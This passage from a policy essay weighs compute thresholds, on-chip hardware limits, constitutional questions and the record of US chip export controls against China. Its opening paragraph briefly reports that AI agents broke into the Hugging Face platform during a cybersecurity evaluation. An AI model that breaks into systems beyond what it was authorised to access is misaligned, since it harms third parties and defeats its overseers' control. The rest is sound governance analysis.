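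Compute measures a project's size, though, not its purpose. A slow export chip slows a weather forecast as much as a weapons simulation. A group that adapts a published model for cyberattacks may need only a few chips for a few hours. Limits on training also come too late for accidents involving models that have already been trained. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A training cap could have helped only by preventing OpenAI from making the agents' models. California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

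Advocates can reply that a threshold only has to identify the projects that deserve a closer look. Similarly, tax authorities audit large companies more often without assuming that they are dishonest. If harmless projects that exceed the threshold get permission within days, the delay does little damage.

This works well for a high threshold, but efficiency gains force regulators to keep lowering it. At 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty's supervision begins, regulators would face a constant stream of ordinary experiments. A fixed limit that spares more harmless work today will also let dangerous work fit below it sooner.

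### A limit can outlast a determined owner

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote several of the main papers making the case for governing compute, is cautious about on-chip mechanisms in his essay *Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* (2024). He supports research on them but thinks people expect too much of them.

He begins by asking what the mechanism is for. A chip can provide an assurance, such as that it has not moved, but a regulator first has to explain which assurance would reduce a particular risk and whether a simpler measure would provide it. If a few large cloud companies own the chips, a reporting duty and an occasional audit may be enough. Hardware mechanisms also share the weaknesses of compute limits in general. Even an unbreakable counter counts only operations, so it does not help if a dangerous model needs fewer operations than the threshold. A mechanism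 also covers only the chips that contain it, and their owners have years of physical access in which to look for flaws.

Growth in supply would partly reduce the problem of old chips. Epoch AI found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If every new chip had a mechanism from today and growth continued at that rate, chips without one would make up 38% of capacity after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. However, their absolute capacity would not shrink until they wore out. Today's stock can already train frontier models, and someone who obtained a small part of it could still train one.

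No reply is as good on security. Current protections are adequate against companies with a lot to lose and doubtful against a government that has the chips in a laboratory. But a limit doesn't have to last forever to be useful, because efficiency gains will eventually undo it anyway. If a limit reduces an owner's computing speed by a factor of *k*, the owner can regain a given ability through better training methods after:

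**years until the limit stops mattering = log *k* ÷ log *g***

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so *k* is about 6.7. With the estimates of *g* above, better methods would make up for the lost speed in one to two years. If an expired licence slowed a chip to 1% of its speed, they would take 2.6 to 5 years. A lock that survives for five years could therefore provide nearly all the benefit that this kind of lock can offer for any particular ability.

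That makes the premise less demanding than it first appears. It also means that even a perfectly secure chip would only delay its owner. But an owner who wants to keep up with the frontier remains at a disadvantage for as long as the lock holds, because unrestricted competitors benefit from better methods too.

### The benefits exceed the costs

It is hard to put a dollar value on the benefits because they depend on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without any limit. Some costs are easier to estimate. If a mechanism slowed every chip by 1%, a company with Anthropic's spending would lose computing time worth about $400 million a year. A company of that size could afford this, and a simple location check would cost much less.

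Privacy depends on what the mechanism reports. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends that chips report only a limited set of facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold. But it also counts snapshots of a model's weights as limited information. Collecting these is much more intrusive than getting a yes-or-no answer about a threshold. The weights are the most valuable thing a developer has, and a regulator who collected them from every company would be a prime target for theft.

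Companies may resist even that. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it open the iPhone of a dead attacker from San Bernardino. Apple argued in court that this would endanger all its customers. The FBI found another way into the phone before a court settled the question. Bernabei and colleagues expect some similar resistance to on-chip checks. In 2024 they also thought such checks might be easier to introduce than critics expected, because the leading AI companies were willing to share safety information with the government. That evidence is fairly weak, because a company can stop voluntary cooperation when it becomes inconvenient.

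Objections about security and trust are harder to weigh. A communication path into every chip creates new targets for attackers, and the dispute over kill switches in the H20 showed that suspicion alone can reduce sales. American allies have doubts too. Bernabei and colleagues quote France's AI Commission, which said that President Biden's 2023 executive order would help reinforce "American dominance". A mechanism that only the US government controls would give such critics a stronger argument than the order's reporting requirement did.

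Opponents worry that whoever can stop dangerous chips can also stop those of a rival company or a critic. Advocates answer that a few companies already control most of the world's AI compute, and that a law can at least require courts and several regulators to agree before chips are stopped. This answer is persuasive in a country with independent courts, but less so where the government controls the courts, because the requirement would do little to restrain how the government used its new power.

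The premise is therefore easiest to accept for mechanisms that reveal one fact and can't stop a chip from running. Whether to accept it for operating licences depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become and how much one trusts the government that issues them.

#### American constitutional questions

The US Constitution would constrain domestic limits in several ways, and courts have not settled how it applies to training an AI model.

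The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, including searches of businesses. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers without giving the owner a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The government has more freedom to search businesses in closely regulated industries, but the Court noted that it had recognised only four such industries, including firearms dealing and mining. The owner of a data centre could argue that compulsory reports from its chips need similar safeguards. Congress could probably address much of this objection by letting owners challenge a demand before they have to comply.

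The First Amendment protects speech, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) a federal appeals court held that this includes computer source code. A developer might also cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The developer would argue that if a state can't single out printing materials, it can't ration the chips used to train a model that writes. The government would reply that a cap restricts the amount of computation, whatever ideas are involved. Courts apply a less demanding test to rules of that kind. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but let the government restrict what the code does. A cap on training thus has a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge, but the draft treaty's ban on publishing better training methods would be far more vulnerable.

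The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. A condition on future chip sales is unlikely to count as a taking, but an order to disable or surrender chips that someone already owns might. Compensation for 1,000 H100s at $25,000 each would come to $25 million.

Export controls raise fewer of these problems. Foreign companies abroad have little protection under the US Constitution, and courts usually defer to the government on trade and national security. This is one reason the United States has gone much further in restricting foreign buyers than its own developers.

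### What the record of export controls shows

The 2022 chip controls are the closest thing to a large test of the whole argument, and their clearest effect is on how much compute China has. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that all of China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone. About a third of that had arrived in breach of the rules, so better enforcement might have made the shortage considerably worse. DeepSeek's engineers blamed regulatory constraints for the size of their cluster, and the fact that companies pay smugglers suggests that Chinese chips are not good enough.

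The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is much less clear. Four years after the controls began, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek-V3 showed that a developer with about 2,000 slowed chips could match leading models of its time. In August 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a Huawei executive's claims that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs and that Chinese models rivalled American ones. The production figures contradict the first claim, but the second was closer to the truth.

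A developer with far less compute than its rival can still be only months behind. Suppose an American developer trains with ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and both use the same methods. If the efficiency of those methods improves sixfold a year, the Chinese developer reaches the same capabilities about 15 months later. If both also increase their compute 2.6-fold a year, the delay falls to about ten months. Published methods, distillation and rented chips would shorten it further. Controls could therefore be working as intended even if the lag is only several months.

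It is also compatible with controls that achieve little, because a follower would probably trail the leader by some months anyway. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed if Nvidia had kept selling its best chips there. A researcher who compares the years before and after 2022 runs into several problems:

- **The controls were weak at first.** Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for about a year, and the H20 after that.
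- **Buyers prepared.** They stockpiled chips and memory before new rules took effect, so the shortage arrived later than the rules.
- **Other things changed.** ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first rule, and spending on AI rose sharply in both countries.
- **Scarcity changes behaviour.** DeepSeek's engineers had more reason to save compute than their American competitors did, and their published methods then helped everyone.

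Nobody can observe how China's AI industry would have developed without the controls. Developers' internal plans would be better evidence, for example if they showed that a laboratory had cancelled a training run because it could not get chips. Similarly, DeepSeek's abandoned attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips suggests that the controls delayed at least one important model, though one case can't establish their average effect.

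The controls may matter more for how widely China can use AI than for how good its best model is. A developer can concentrate scarce chips on one training run, but serving millions of users takes chips all the time. The memory shortage affects serving most, since generating answers depends on fast memory. The controls have therefore worked much better for an exporting government that mainly worries about large numbers of AI agents in the Chinese economy or military than for one that hoped to keep China from training a dangerous model.

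### What each policy needs

| Premise | Export control | Domestic regulation | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Much compute | Only that more compute gives an advantage | True of the largest developers | Small secret projects must be unable to succeed |
| 2. Concentrated supply | Essential, in friendly countries | Helpful | Essential, and China must take part |
| 3. Sparing harmless work | Less important, since foreigners bear most of the cost | Essential | Essential, or members will leave |
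| 4. Outlasting the owner | Essential for on-chip limits, since smugglers break the law anyway | Helpful, since courts can punish owners | Essential, unless inspectors can make up for weak chips |
| 5. Benefits exceed costs | For the exporting country | For its own citizens, within the constitution | For every member |

Export controls can still be useful if dangerous models take relatively little compute to train. If such a model needs only 10^25 FLOP, a chip shortage no longer prevents China from training one, but it still limits how many copies China can run. The controls depend much more on China's reliance on foreign chips. If Huawei could supply the Chinese market by itself, a ban on American chips would mostly hurt Nvidia. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain, which favours the United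 States for now.

A domestic law can work without a monopoly on chips or unbreakable hardware, because a government can fine a company, inspect its offices and question its staff wherever its chips come from. Kaplan's disclosure matters more for a domestic law, because a threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses models that lawmakers probably meant to cover. They could lower the threshold, or apply the law to any developer that spends above a certain amount on compute. The second option would stay effective for longer, since it covers the developers most likely to find new abilities first, however efficiently they train each model.

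A treaty to prevent superintelligence has the hardest task, because it has to stop the first dangerous model anywhere and fails if one small group succeeds in secret. It also needs cooperation from governments that distrust one another's chips. Delay weakens the first premise in particular. Bernabei and colleagues note that eleven years passed between the first American plan for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the start of the International Atomic Energy Agency. If training efficiency improved only 2.5-fold a year for that long, a given ability would need about one 25,000th of the compute it needs today, and 16 H100s could match the result of today's 10^26 FLOP run in about a week. The trend may not last eleven years, but negotiators who expected even half of this would have to reach an agreement much faster than the nuclear powers did, or persuade governments to restrict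 research on training methods before the rest of the treaty was ready.
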